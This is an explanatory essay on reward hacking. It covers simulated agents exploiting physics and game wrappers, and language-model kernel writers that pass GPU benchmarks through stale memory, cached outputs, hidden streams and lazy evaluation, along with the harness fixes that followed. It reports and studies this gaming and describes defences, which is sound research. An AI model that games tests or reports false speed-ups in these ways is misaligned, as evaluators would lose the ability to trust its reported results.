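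OpenAI attributes surfing to how the agents move. Dharna and colleagues quote this explanation but also call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, which is less accurate. MuJoCo applied the force that OpenAI had specified, and the same movement rule would allow surfing in an engine with perfect collisions. One fix would be to let agents push themselves only while they are touching the floor.

The researchers left surfing in the environment, though Quanta Magazine reports that they had not expected it. In their paper, they list it fifth among six strategies offered as evidence of emergent tool use, and they also cite it as an example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Two of the six strategies depend on this defect, because hiders locked up the boxes only to stop seekers from surfing on them. The paper's finding that competition pushes agents to invent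 new strategies still holds, because the agents were adapting to the physics they had. But surfing is poor evidence for the paper's further claim that competition produces skills relevant to humans.

The hiders' defence didn't fully prevent surfing either. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. But one or two hiders often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward continued to fall after they had learned the defence. Surfing was also hard to detect from statistics on the agents' behaviour. Boxes moved only slightly more during the main part of the game once surfing began, and someone who wasn't watching could have explained the increase in many ways.

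### Ramps that went through walls

Hiders also forced ramps out of the arena, where seekers couldn't reach them. According to Dharna and colleagues, a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle until it went through the wall. This is a true contact error, probably caused by soft contacts. A steady push drives an object into a soft wall until the wall's resistance balances the push, and in a corner the engine must resolve forces from two walls and the agent at once. If the ramp sinks more than halfway through, the shortest way out is on the far side. A ramp also tapers to a thin edge, which may be why the angle mattered.

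The exploit of moving ramps outside the walls worked better for hiders than locking them at the edge of the arena, the defence they had learned within the rules. Seekers could still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, but they could not use a ramp outside the walls for climbing or surfing.

According to Packt Hub, seekers also learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. A wedged ramp that overlaps the wall could store energy as Sims's corners did, but the published descriptions don't establish that this caused the launches.

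Neither account describes a fix for these two exploits. The main game penalized agents for leaving the arena but not for moving objects out of it. In a smaller arena that Baker and colleagues used for illustration, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside, which would have discouraged hiders from pushing ramps out. OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways.

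One surprising use of contact involved no physics error. In a variant of hide-and-seek, seekers collected food while hiders tried to protect it. During the preparation period, the seekers couldn't act, but the hiders could push them. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion time steps of training, the hiders instead learned to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues present this as another example of complex behaviour emerging from competition. It is also an exploit if they meant the seekers to stay where they were, but the rules didn't specify this.

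### Which exploits could work on a real robot

The hide-and-seek agents and Sims's creatures existed only in simulation, but basic physics rules out most of their tricks in the real world. Solid objects don't pass through each other or release free energy when they touch, so a real robot could neither push an intact ramp through a solid wall nor jump by clapping. Surfing would fail because a real robot has to push against something. Behaviour that exploits a defect in the physics is therefore likely to fail on hardware. A missing rule can produce behaviour that transfers, such as running away behind a shield, which would work in an open field.

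A robot can also use contact in strange ways while obeying the physics. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Batra and colleagues (2024), who wanted a simulated humanoid to move in as many different ways as possible. They classified each gait by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a share of zero was impossible. Then they removed the rule that ended a run when the robot's torso dropped too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to move itself with its hips, keeping its feet off the ground almost all the time. A real humanoid might manage something similar, although friction and damage to its hips would probably make this impractical.

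### A contact penalty that was always zero

A contact error can also go unnoticed because it changes the reward without any visible effect on the simulation. Ant is a standard test in which a four-legged MuJoCo robot learns to run forwards. The robot earns 1 point for each step in which it stays upright, plus a reward for speed, and loses a small amount for large motor commands and for contact forces. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, warns on its *Ant* documentation page that in versions up to Ant-v3, the contact forces can always read as zero with newer releases of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo. The contact penalty is then always zero too.

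Users had already reported the problem in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, where they also found the fault in a humanoid test and noted that the reward now differed from that in earlier versions. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) ran 10 million steps of random actions, and every contact reading was zero.

These reports document a bug, but they don't show that any agent exploited it, and the penalty's formula suggests there was little to gain. The penalty is

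0.0005 × ‖F‖²,

where F lists the contact forces and torques on the robot's 13 body parts, six numbers for each, after the software has limited every number to between −1 and 1. The sum of 78 squares can't exceed 78, so the penalty can't exceed 0.039 points a step, or 39 points over a full run of 1,000 steps. Staying upright earns 1,000 points over the same run.

Even a working penalty would barely discourage hard landings. The robot weighs 911 grams, so standing still puts more than 2 newtons on each foot on average, which is already above the limit. Landing ten times harder on that foot would not increase the penalty for the vertical force. The missing readings may have mattered more as observations, because they made up 84 of the 111 numbers that JamesKCS's agent received at each step. An agent trained without them had no direct sense of touch. The fault also made scores from different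 software versions harder to compare.

The Farama Foundation recommends an older release for anyone who needs contact forces in the early versions of Ant. Version 4 omitted the contact-force readings and the contact penalty by default, and version 5 restored them.

Version 5 also fixed a smaller bug that could award the point for staying upright even when the robot had fallen. By default, a run ends as soon as the torso drops below 20 centimetres, so a fallen robot could collect only one undeserved point.

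## Game engines and their wrappers: Q*bert, StarCraft II, Minecraft and NetHack

A video game used for training is a simulator that somebody else wrote, usually for people to play. Researchers connect an agent to the game through a wrapper, the part of the harness that translates between the two and calculates the reward. Either the game or the wrapper can contain a bug. Even when both work as intended, the people who wrote the wrapper may have misunderstood what the game's data mean.

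Even routine wrapper settings can change a game. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games using only every fourth frame, which saves computing time. For Space Invaders, they used every third frame so that the agent could see the laser.

### Q*bert: a bug in the game

In Q*bert, the player must hop onto every platform of a pyramid to finish a level while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their agents with an evolution strategy, a simple search method from the 1970s. In each round, it makes 798 copies of a neural network, adds random noise to each, and lets each copy play one game. It then averages the 50 best copies, weighted by rank, to produce the next network. The top copy gets about 8% of the weight regardless of its winning margin. A single lucky game therefore changes the network only a little, and the method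 settles on a bug only if copies keep triggering it in later rounds.

The agents found two odd strategies. In one, the agent collected some points, stopped trying to finish the level, and waited for an enemy to come right next to it. It then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy gave it enough points to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick. This is a reward problem, like the circling boat in CoastRunners, because nothing in the game malfunctioned. The strategy also depended on each run continuing after the agent lost a life, which the researchers allowed so that it could learn strategies that span several lives.

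In the other strategy, the agent finished the first level and then jumped between platforms in what looked like a random order. The platforms began to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching almost a million points by the time limit, but the game did not move on to the second level. The researchers could not explain this but call it an in-game bug. That seems likely, although a fault in the emulator (the program that imitates the old console) could look the same. Either way, the wrapper correctly reported the score the game awarded.

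The table shows average scores over 30 test games for three separate training runs of each method. The second method is a more specialised evolution strategy from OpenAI, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues reimplemented for comparison.

| Training, ordered by score | Simple evolution strategy | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Second | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
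| Third | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

Judging by these scores, only one of the three networks trained with the simple method learned to use the bug. That network still scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in a short random wait at the start. If its scores in the other eight were similar, the average and spread imply roughly 970,000 points in each of those games and a few thousand in each of the 22. A researcher who watched five games would have had about a 21% chance of missing the bug.

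### StarCraft II: a handover at the boundary

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, is a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. In each battle, a small army whose units are each controlled by a separate learning agent fights another small army controlled by the game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules. The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents. The agents' goal is to win as often as possible.

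In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Jakob Foerster, who worked on these experiments, describes an early failure. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they found the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The simulator then returned control of the units to the built-in AI, which was fairly competent and won battles for them.

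A commercial game has to control units that no player is commanding, so it makes sense for it to fall back on its own AI. Winning is also the right thing to reward in a battle. But the wrapper rewarded a win without checking who had commanded the army. In the notation used earlier, P′ differed from P beyond the boundary, because what happened there no longer depended on the agents' actions.

Suppose the two armies are equally strong, so the built-in AI wins half its battles against itself, and untrained agents win one battle in fifty. Leaving the area raises the agents' win rate from 2% to 50%, and they only have to learn to walk in one direction. Fighting becomes the better strategy only once they can beat the built-in AI more than half the time, and agents that always leave get no practice at fighting.

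These experiments used no reward shaping, which means extra rewards for partial progress. When the designers did add shaping, they rewarded agents for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. But the shields of one of the game's races, the Protoss, grow back, so agents learned to let them recover and then damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. When winning was the only thing rewarded, agents could collect the reward without fighting.

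The researchers fixed the handover by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. The published account doesn't specify whether units now stop at the edge or stay under the agents' control beyond it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers could instead have penalised agents for triggering the handover. That would have been less reliable, because the penalty would have to outweigh the benefit of leaving, which is 0.48 of a win for the beginner in the example above. The new boundary logic removes that benefit altogether.

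### Minecraft: items that nobody had crafted

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft with a simulated keyboard and mouse. They first trained a model to imitate the players in about 70,000 hours of online video. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that often takes a skilled person more than twenty.

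The task requires a long chain of items. The player turns logs into planks and planks into a crafting table, places the table on the ground and uses it to make a wooden pickaxe. That pickaxe can mine the stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and so on. The wrapper rewarded the agent for each item in the chain, with 1 point for a crafting table, 1 for a wooden pickaxe, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe.

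Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in this scheme. Minecraft has a recipe book that fills the crafting grid with ingredients when the player clicks on an item. If the player clicks and then closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory without being made. This phantom item consumes no materials, and the player can't use it. The game does not count it as crafted, but the wrapper counted it as obtained and gave the reward.

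The glitch depends on timing, like a race condition. Human players have no reason to practise it, because the item is worthless to them. The item was nearly worthless to the agent too, since an agent can't place a phantom crafting table and so can't make a wooden pickaxe or anything that comes after it.

Training can still favour such a dead end. The wrapper rewarded only one crafting table per run, and the discount factor was 0.999, so a reward lost 0.1% of its value with each step of delay. Suppose a phantom table earns its point 500 steps sooner than a real one, but a real table can lead, another 1,500 steps later, to four more points for a wooden pickaxe, stone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace. When the agent could take the phantom, the phantom is worth 1 point. The real table is worth about 0.61, plus 0.54 if the agent gets all the later items. The real table is therefore the better choice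 only if the agent gets those items more than about 73% of the time, which rarely happens early in training.

This helps explain why the starting model mattered. OpenAI ran the reinforcement learning from its general model and also from an "early-game model", which was further trained on videos of the first few minutes of play. Before any reinforcement learning, the early-game model already made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the general model. The agent trained from it did not develop the phantom-crafting habit. After about 1.4 million runs, that agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of runs and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Its average reward was 25, compared with about 13 for the agent that started from the general model.

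According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers hypothesise that the early-game model was already good enough at basic crafting to reach the later rewards. Once an agent does so regularly, it loses more than it gains by taking a phantom item. The researchers also penalised both agents for drifting away from the behaviour of their starting models, and this penalty fell to about 14% of its initial strength during training. Without it, the early-game agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. But the penalty can't be the main reason this agent avoided the glitch, since the general model had the same one.

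The two accounts differ on how badly the general model did. Dharna and colleagues say it failed to learn even the steps that lead to a pickaxe. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that it learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the ore. Mining iron ore takes a real stone pickaxe, so the agent in *VPT* must have made real tools. The accounts may describe different training runs. Phantom items may also have interfered later in the crafting sequence, since a phantom furnace would earn a point but smelt nothing. *VPT* suggests a simpler reason, that the starting model was too unlikely to smelt iron by chance.

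### NetHack: hallucinating the goal

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its map with text symbols. The NetHack Learning Environment, a wrapper for training agents on it, includes a task that awards 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) reported in *Motif* what they believed was the first real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

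Their method adds a reward based on a language model's preferences. They gave Llama 2 pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "You kill the newt!", and prompted it to choose the one that suggested better progress. They then trained a second network to predict these preferences from a message. Its output became the added reward, which shrank when a message was repeated within a run.

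The trained agent almost never went past the first level. Instead, it did the following:

- it survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations;
- it killed the mold and ate the corpse;
- it found another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first;
- it waited until the monster looked like the Oracle.

By design, a hallucinating player in NetHack sees monsters as other, randomly chosen monsters, and their appearance keeps changing. The wrapper checked whether the character next to the agent looked like the Oracle, so it declared the task complete when hallucination made an adjacent monster look like the Oracle.

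The agent had to be peaceful because killing the monster would have stopped its appearance from changing. If a hallucination lasts 200 turns and the monster takes one of 400 equally likely appearances each turn, the chance that it looks like the Oracle at least once is 1 − (399/400)²⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, while Dharna and colleagues report 40%. The agent rarely left the first level, so hallucinated Oracles must account for most of the successes in either figure. When the researchers changed the task so that the agent could complete it only while not hallucinating, their method still succeeded in some runs, but less often.

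### What a clean record is worth

Earlier methods had not found the hallucination trick. The comparison agents in the *Motif* experiments made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task, by intended or unintended means. Three of them used well-known techniques that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent trained on the task's own reward didn't find the trick either.

The number of steps may explain this. Suppose a weak agent has a 5% chance of surviving until it meets a yellow mold, a 50% chance of killing it, a 1% chance of eating it, a 10% chance of then leaving other monsters alone, and a 40% chance of seeing the Oracle. It would complete the sequence in one run out of 100,000. Llama 2's preferences favoured killing monsters, and the messages they ranked highest included offers of a corpse to eat. If the extra reward raised each of the first three chances to 50%, the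 sequence would occur in one run out of 200, often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

A fault in a wrapper can also block an exploit by accident. Klissarov and colleagues found that the NetHack wrapper's "eat" command did not work for most of the items an agent carried, so they added a way to eat them. This repair may have been unrelated to the hallucination trick, because a fresh corpse lies on the ground, not in the agent's inventory. But fixing a wrapper generally gives the agent access to more of the game, including any exploits the fault had blocked.

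Earlier agents' failure to find the exploit was weak evidence that the task was sound. If an agent never uses an exploit in 100,000 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of using it is below about 3 in 100,000. This limit applies only to the agent tested, and a more capable one may use the exploit in a third of its runs. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of reward hacks, since better search may find hacks that earlier methods missed.

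Even the same method can expose a bug in one experiment and miss it in another. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. If they had used only the second wording, they might have published a real success and missed the defect. Whether the Q*bert bug appeared depended on the training run, and phantom crafting depended on the starting model. A claim that an environment is free of such bugs should therefore specify which agents have been trained in it, and how many times.

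### Rewards that read a display

The Minecraft and NetHack wrappers had the same weakness, because both paid for what the game displayed and not for what was true in it. Let O(s) be the display that the game produces in state s. The designers want to reward a set of goal states, G, but the wrapper pays for a set of displays, D. This works only if

O(s) ∈ D implies s ∈ G,

which means that no other state may produce a display that looks like success. A designer who thinks about ordinary play may never come across an exception. In these two games the exceptions were a half-finished click and a drugged player.

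One solution is to read the game's underlying state. Minecraft did not register a crafting event for phantom items, so a wrapper that counted crafting events would not have rewarded the agent for them. Another is to read more of the display. NetHack prints "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen while the player is hallucinating, so the wrapper could have ruled out false Oracles without any hidden information.

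Sometimes the underlying state is not available. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged from video clips whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The clips showed only one angle, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Reading the true state doesn't guarantee a sound reward, either. In StarCraft II, the enemy army really was dead, but the wrapper's reward was wrong because it relied on that result as proof of how the agents had achieved it.

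### Whether using a glitch is legitimate play

Speedrunners try to finish games as fast as possible, and many openly use glitches. By their standards, an agent that finds a new bug in Q*bert has played very well. Chrabaszcz and colleagues seem somewhat sympathetic to this view, since they list the bug and its record score among their contributions.

A surprising strategy is not necessarily an exploit. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought its operator had made a mistake. But the move was legal, and AlphaGo won the game, as its designers had wanted. Human players have since learned from the move.

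But speedrunners commonly keep separate categories for runs with and without glitches, and a record counts only in its own category. Whether an agent's score is legitimate similarly depends on what the researchers wanted it to measure. The million points are legitimate if they wanted the highest possible score in this version of Q*bert, but misleading if they wanted to compare two learning algorithms. On the estimate above, the simple method's best network scored only a few thousand points in games without the bug, so it would have lost to OpenAI's best network, which scored 12,775 every time.

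The comparison with speedrunning is weaker for the other three cases. A speedrunner's glitch works within the game, so the game itself reaches its ending or awards the points. Minecraft gave the agent nothing it could use, and the monster in NetHack was not the Oracle, so only the wrappers registered a success. StarCraft II is less clear-cut because the army did win. But the researchers wanted agents that could control an army, and a player who hands the controls to the computer hasn't shown that skill.

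## Stale memory and unfinished work in GPU program benchmarks

The Minecraft and NetHack wrappers rewarded agents based on what a display showed. A benchmark for GPU programs instead uses the contents of a block of memory and the time on a clock. Either reading can be wrong, and such errors have produced false speed-ups of more than a hundred times.

### How the benchmark works

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide, so researchers want AI systems to write them.

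Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* is a widely used test of this skill. It contains 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. They range from single operations to whole neural networks, and the system has to write a kernel that does the same job faster. The harness runs the PyTorch version, called the reference, and the candidate kernel on the same random inputs. It checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance, times both programs, and calculates

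speed-up = reference time / candidate time.

This score has no upper limit. If the reference takes 1 millisecond, a good kernel might take 0.7 and score 1.4. A kernel that does nothing might take 0.005 milliseconds and score 200, so one successful exploit can outscore any honest kernel.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe how language models first translate PyTorch code into a working kernel. In each later round the models propose four new kernels, the harness tests and times them, and the next prompt includes up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The models don't change, but the search keeps whatever scores well and produces variations on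 it, much as artificial evolution did with Sims's swimmers.

Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The speed-ups in the paper were mostly much smaller. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52× on those tasks and 1.34× on all 250.

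A Twitter user called main_horse soon tested one of the published kernels, which had a claimed speed-up of 150 times, and found that it was about three times slower than PyTorch. A TechCrunch report, reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, mentions this slowdown and quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who said Sakana's original code was subtly wrong.

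Sakana then said publicly that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana added that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways, apologised, and promised revised results. Lange and colleagues thank main_horse in the amended paper and say the exploit worked "in a small percentage of cases". Even if that is true, it is not very reassuring, because a search for the highest speed-up will tend to rank those cases first. The newsletter Import AI (2025) commented that the system had in effect graded its own work.

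Sakana's researchers had some warning. According to Halfacree, they had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. METR had also published kernel experiments six days before the announcement, in which it excluded one result that was far too fast. That kernel had probably received memory that still contained the reference's answer.

### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

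When a program no longer needs a block of GPU memory, PyTorch usually keeps the block for later use, because requesting new memory from the GPU is slow. It doesn't erase the contents. Suppose a task produces a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which takes up 64 mebibytes. The exploit then works like this:

1. The reference runs and writes the correct answer into a block of that size.
2. The harness copies the answer somewhere else for the later comparison and frees the block.
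3. The candidate asks for 64 mebibytes for its own output. It uses a command called torch.empty, which saves time by not clearing the memory first, and PyTorch hands it the block that has just become free.
4. The candidate writes nothing.
5. The harness compares the candidate's block with its copy of the answer. They match, because the reference wrote both.

Some tasks leave a copy of the correct answer in freed memory even if the harness never frees the reference's final output. In one KernelBench task, the reference multiplies two lower-triangular matrices, which contain only zeros above the diagonal, then sets everything above the diagonal of the product to zero. The second step changes nothing because the product already has zeros there. PyTorch stores the product and the final output in separate blocks of memory, and it frees the product's block with the correct answer still in it.

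A language model could write such a kernel by mistake. If a kernel fails to start, or a wrong setting makes it fill only a sixteenth of the output, the old memory supplies whatever the kernel didn't write. The harness then records a correct result in a fraction of the normal time, and the search builds on that kernel. With the correct setting, the kernel has to compute the whole output and may be slower than PyTorch.

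main_horse exposed the problem by running the two programs in both orders. The suspicious kernel passed only when the reference ran first. When the candidate ran first, its block contained whatever had been there before, and the comparison failed. A kernel that really computes its output gives the same answer in either order.

Changing the inputs doesn't block the exploit if the reference always runs just before the candidate, because the reference leaves the correct answer for each new input in memory. Lange and colleagues say they checked their best kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs, and these leftover answers may be why the check wasn't enough. A harness can block the exploit more directly by filling free memory with invalid numbers before the candidate starts.

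### Results saved from earlier calls

A kernel can also save its own earlier output. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write fast kernels, rewarding it for the speed-up on KernelBench. Some of the resulting programs stored each output under the memory address of its input. If a later input had the same address, the program returned the stored output without calculating anything.

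The data at a memory address can change while the address stays the same. PyTorch often puts a new input in the memory block that held the previous one. The stored output then comes from an earlier input, and the correctness check should reject it. Li and colleagues report that a few such programs passed anyway, because the old and new outputs differed by less than the tolerance.

This is easiest when a task's output hardly depends on its input. For example, the softmax operation turns n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so a task that then averages them always gives 1/n. METR removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks for this and similar faults. In some other tasks, it varied the neural network's weights so that a stored answer would be wrong. It also found networks that kept internal state from one call to the next, and changed them to take that state as an input.

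A program can also use saved results to exploit the timing procedure. The first few calls to a GPU program are often slow, so most harnesses make some untimed warm-up calls. If the timed calls use the same inputs, the program can do its work during the warm-up and return saved results during the timed calls. Even if the inputs differ, it may be able to count its calls and change its behaviour when timing starts.

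GPU MODE, a community that runs kernel-writing competitions, had a related problem in one of its harnesses. nataliakokoromyti's *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing* describes how a program could do the work of 15 timed calls in one launch and have the other 14 calls look up stored results. If each problem is too small to keep the whole GPU busy, a batch of 15 may take little longer than one. Dividing the total time by 15 then gives about a fifteenth of the true time per call.

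An earlier fix copied the inputs and shuffled their order, but nataliakokoromyti says this was insufficient and proposes timing each call separately. The batch would then appear as one slow call and 14 that take almost no time. The harness would still need to flag that pattern, because the average of the 15 times would be as misleading as before.

### Work that the timer missed

The main processor adds jobs to a GPU queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for them to finish. The GPU works through each stream in order, but it can work on several streams at once. To time a program, KernelBench put a start marker in the main stream, ran the program, and put an end marker in the same stream. The GPU recorded the time when it reached each marker.

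Suppose a program runs a 10-millisecond calculation in a second stream. The main stream has nothing between its two markers, so the GPU may reach the end marker after 0.05 milliseconds. The harness waits for all streams only after the end marker, so the output is complete and correct when it is read. The program has done all its work, but the harness records a 200-fold speed-up.

This is a race condition in which the end marker is almost always recorded before the second stream finishes. Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs from their first training run (32.8%) used extra streams in this way. The overall speed-up was 18x. If the other 168 programs averaged about 3x, as the final system did, those 82 must have averaged nearly 50x.

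They concluded that changing the prompt would not be enough, so they changed the timer to make the main stream wait for the program's other streams before it reaches the end marker. Their published code does this only for programs flagged as using new streams, and it works from a list of those streams, so the timer would still miss work on any stream missing from the list. Waiting for every stream on the GPU before recording the end time would avoid this.

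Extra streams are also a legitimate way to make a program faster, because they let independent calculations run at the same time. METR excluded 17 solutions that used them because it could not measure their speed properly, so it may have excluded some good kernels.

Even without a second stream, a program can postpone work until after the timer stops. In what Li and colleagues call lazy evaluation, the program returns an object that looks like a matrix but contains only the two inputs and a method for multiplying them. The object does the multiplication only when the harness compares the output with the reference, after timing has ended. GitHub users spotted this trick. The researchers now check, before the timer stops, that the output is an ordinary PyTorch matrix with its own memory on the right device.

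### Repairs and what gets past them

Li and colleagues took several steps to limit random timing errors. Each candidate had a GPU to itself and ran for 30 minutes, alternating with the reference in random order. If the speed-up was above 3, or more than twice the previous best, they repeated the test on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two agreed to within 10%. Repeating the test can catch a GPU that happened to run slowly or quickly, but it can't catch work done on a hidden stream, because the timer misses that work on any GPU.

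They therefore added defences against exploits. When the reward jumped, a second language model examined the code, with the three most similar known exploits as examples. They also limited how much any one result could influence training by capping the reward at 1.5 standard deviations from the average. They justify the number by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already significant, which confuses standard deviations of reward with multiples of speed. The cap is still useful, because a false 100-fold speed-up influences training no more than a result that just reaches the limit.

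Basic arithmetic can rule out some results without any knowledge of the exploit. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. This takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so no kernel that does all the work can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the GPU can do this while it calculates, so the minimum is still 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is shorter, it skipped work or interfered with the timing. This check misses exploits that take longer than the minimum, such as a kernel that does half the work at a normal speed.

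The update also made many tasks bigger. Some had run for only a few microseconds, so starting a kernel could take much longer than its calculations. The reference time for one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab lists memory reuse and badly synchronised timers among the exploits it has seen, and warns that new ones appear even after it patches the old ones.

In January 2026, Wafer, a start-up that uses AI agents to write kernels, found a kernel that appeared to run 104.89 times faster than PyTorch. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes the kernel, which was meant to multiply an input by a matrix and apply softmax. It requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the AMD chip could provide, but an older version of AMD's software ran it anyway. The kernel read and wrote memory it had never initialized, and returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

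The garbage passed because the harness accepted errors of up to 0.001, which is much larger than a typical value in the output. Each row had 16,384 values that added up to 1, so the average was about 0.00006. A kernel that returned only zeros would usually have passed.

The kernel's impossible speed revealed the problem. Wafer says it implied about 1,000 times the chip's peak rate for 32-bit arithmetic, but that figure seems to be a mistake. AMD's published peak is about 163 trillion operations a second, and the result implies about 20 times that.

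Wafer already ran each kernel several times to look for hidden streams, but it compared only the times and discarded the outputs. It now also requires the outputs to be bit-for-bit identical when the inputs and random seed are the same. This catches the faulty kernel because the contents of the stray memory vary between runs. Wafer also empties PyTorch's cache of free memory between timings, so that leftover data are less likely to make those contents the same in each run.

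A kernel that always returns zeros would pass this determinism check, and so might one that reads the reference's leftover answer from the same block of memory each time. The check can also reject legitimate kernels. Some fast kernels add numbers in whatever order they become ready, and because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digits of the sum.

GPU MODE's *PyGPUBench* assumes that the program is trying to cheat. A Python program can replace the functions of the harness that runs it, so GPU MODE wrote the core of the timer in compiled C++ and runs the benchmark in a separate process. The harness writes its results to a file that the tested program can't reopen by name. It also does the following:

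- it hides the inputs in memory that PyTorch has no record of, and copies them back just before the timed call;
- it leaves wrong values in under 1% of the input until the last moment, so a program that starts early calculates from bad data;
- it starts checking the output as soon as the kernel finishes, in random order, so a program can't rely on a second stream to fill in the later parts while the check is still reading the earlier ones.

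The timer still has to share a process, and therefore memory, with the kernel it times. GPU MODE admits that this leaves the timer open to attack, but thinks a language model is unlikely to write the sophisticated low-level code needed. That assumption is probably the weakest part of the design, because models are quickly getting better at writing such code.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes KernelGuard, which screens entries to GPU competitions whose evaluation code is public. It applies fixed rules, rejects physically impossible speeds, and passes other suspicious code to a language model that can use tools. When the model flags a new exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes another fixed rule. Over 32 days and three competitions, the share of hacked entries fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998)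 after KernelGuard came into use.

The ninefold drop is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Competitors may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, and nobody can count the exploits that escaped detection. Strict screening can also block legitimate entries. In the blog post *reward hacking false positives*, a competitor says an automatic checker blocked their kernel for reward hacking after they added a standard setting for hiding memory delays. The kernel had passed every correctness test, and the language model's review in the same report classed it as legitimate.

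Mistakes in a harness can also change scores when no program exploits them. Arellano, writing for Wafer, ran 27 experiments on a timing fault that took three lines of code to fix. He argues that the most dangerous errors are those just large enough to change a ranking without looking odd. Wafer has added the fault to the catalogue on its public leaderboard, launched with *Introducing KernelArena*.

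### How much faster the kernels really are

Sakana's later benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels with several sets of inputs and starting weights. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, first reran an improved version of their system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. When they excluded the almost 90 tasks they judged faulty, the average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

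In one of the faulty tasks, the last steps take a softmax over a single number, which always gives 1. The generated kernel used the constant 1 and scored 123.6. Its code still included the loops for the computationally heavy earlier steps, but it never used their result, so the compiler could delete them. The kernel would have passed checks on memory, streams and determinism, because its output is correct for every input.

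The table compares the main results. The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models, GPUs and kinds of average.

| Work | First or headline speed-up | Speed-up after corrections | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer | 10 to 100 on common operations | about 1.1 to 2 (preliminary) | Repairs to the harness |
| Lange and colleagues | 3.13 on average | 1.49 on average | Removing faulty tasks |
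| Li and colleagues | 18 overall | 3.12 mean, 1.42 median | Waiting for all streams |
| METR | – | 1.81 with o3-mini, 2.01 with the best of all models | Removing faulty tasks and suspect solutions |

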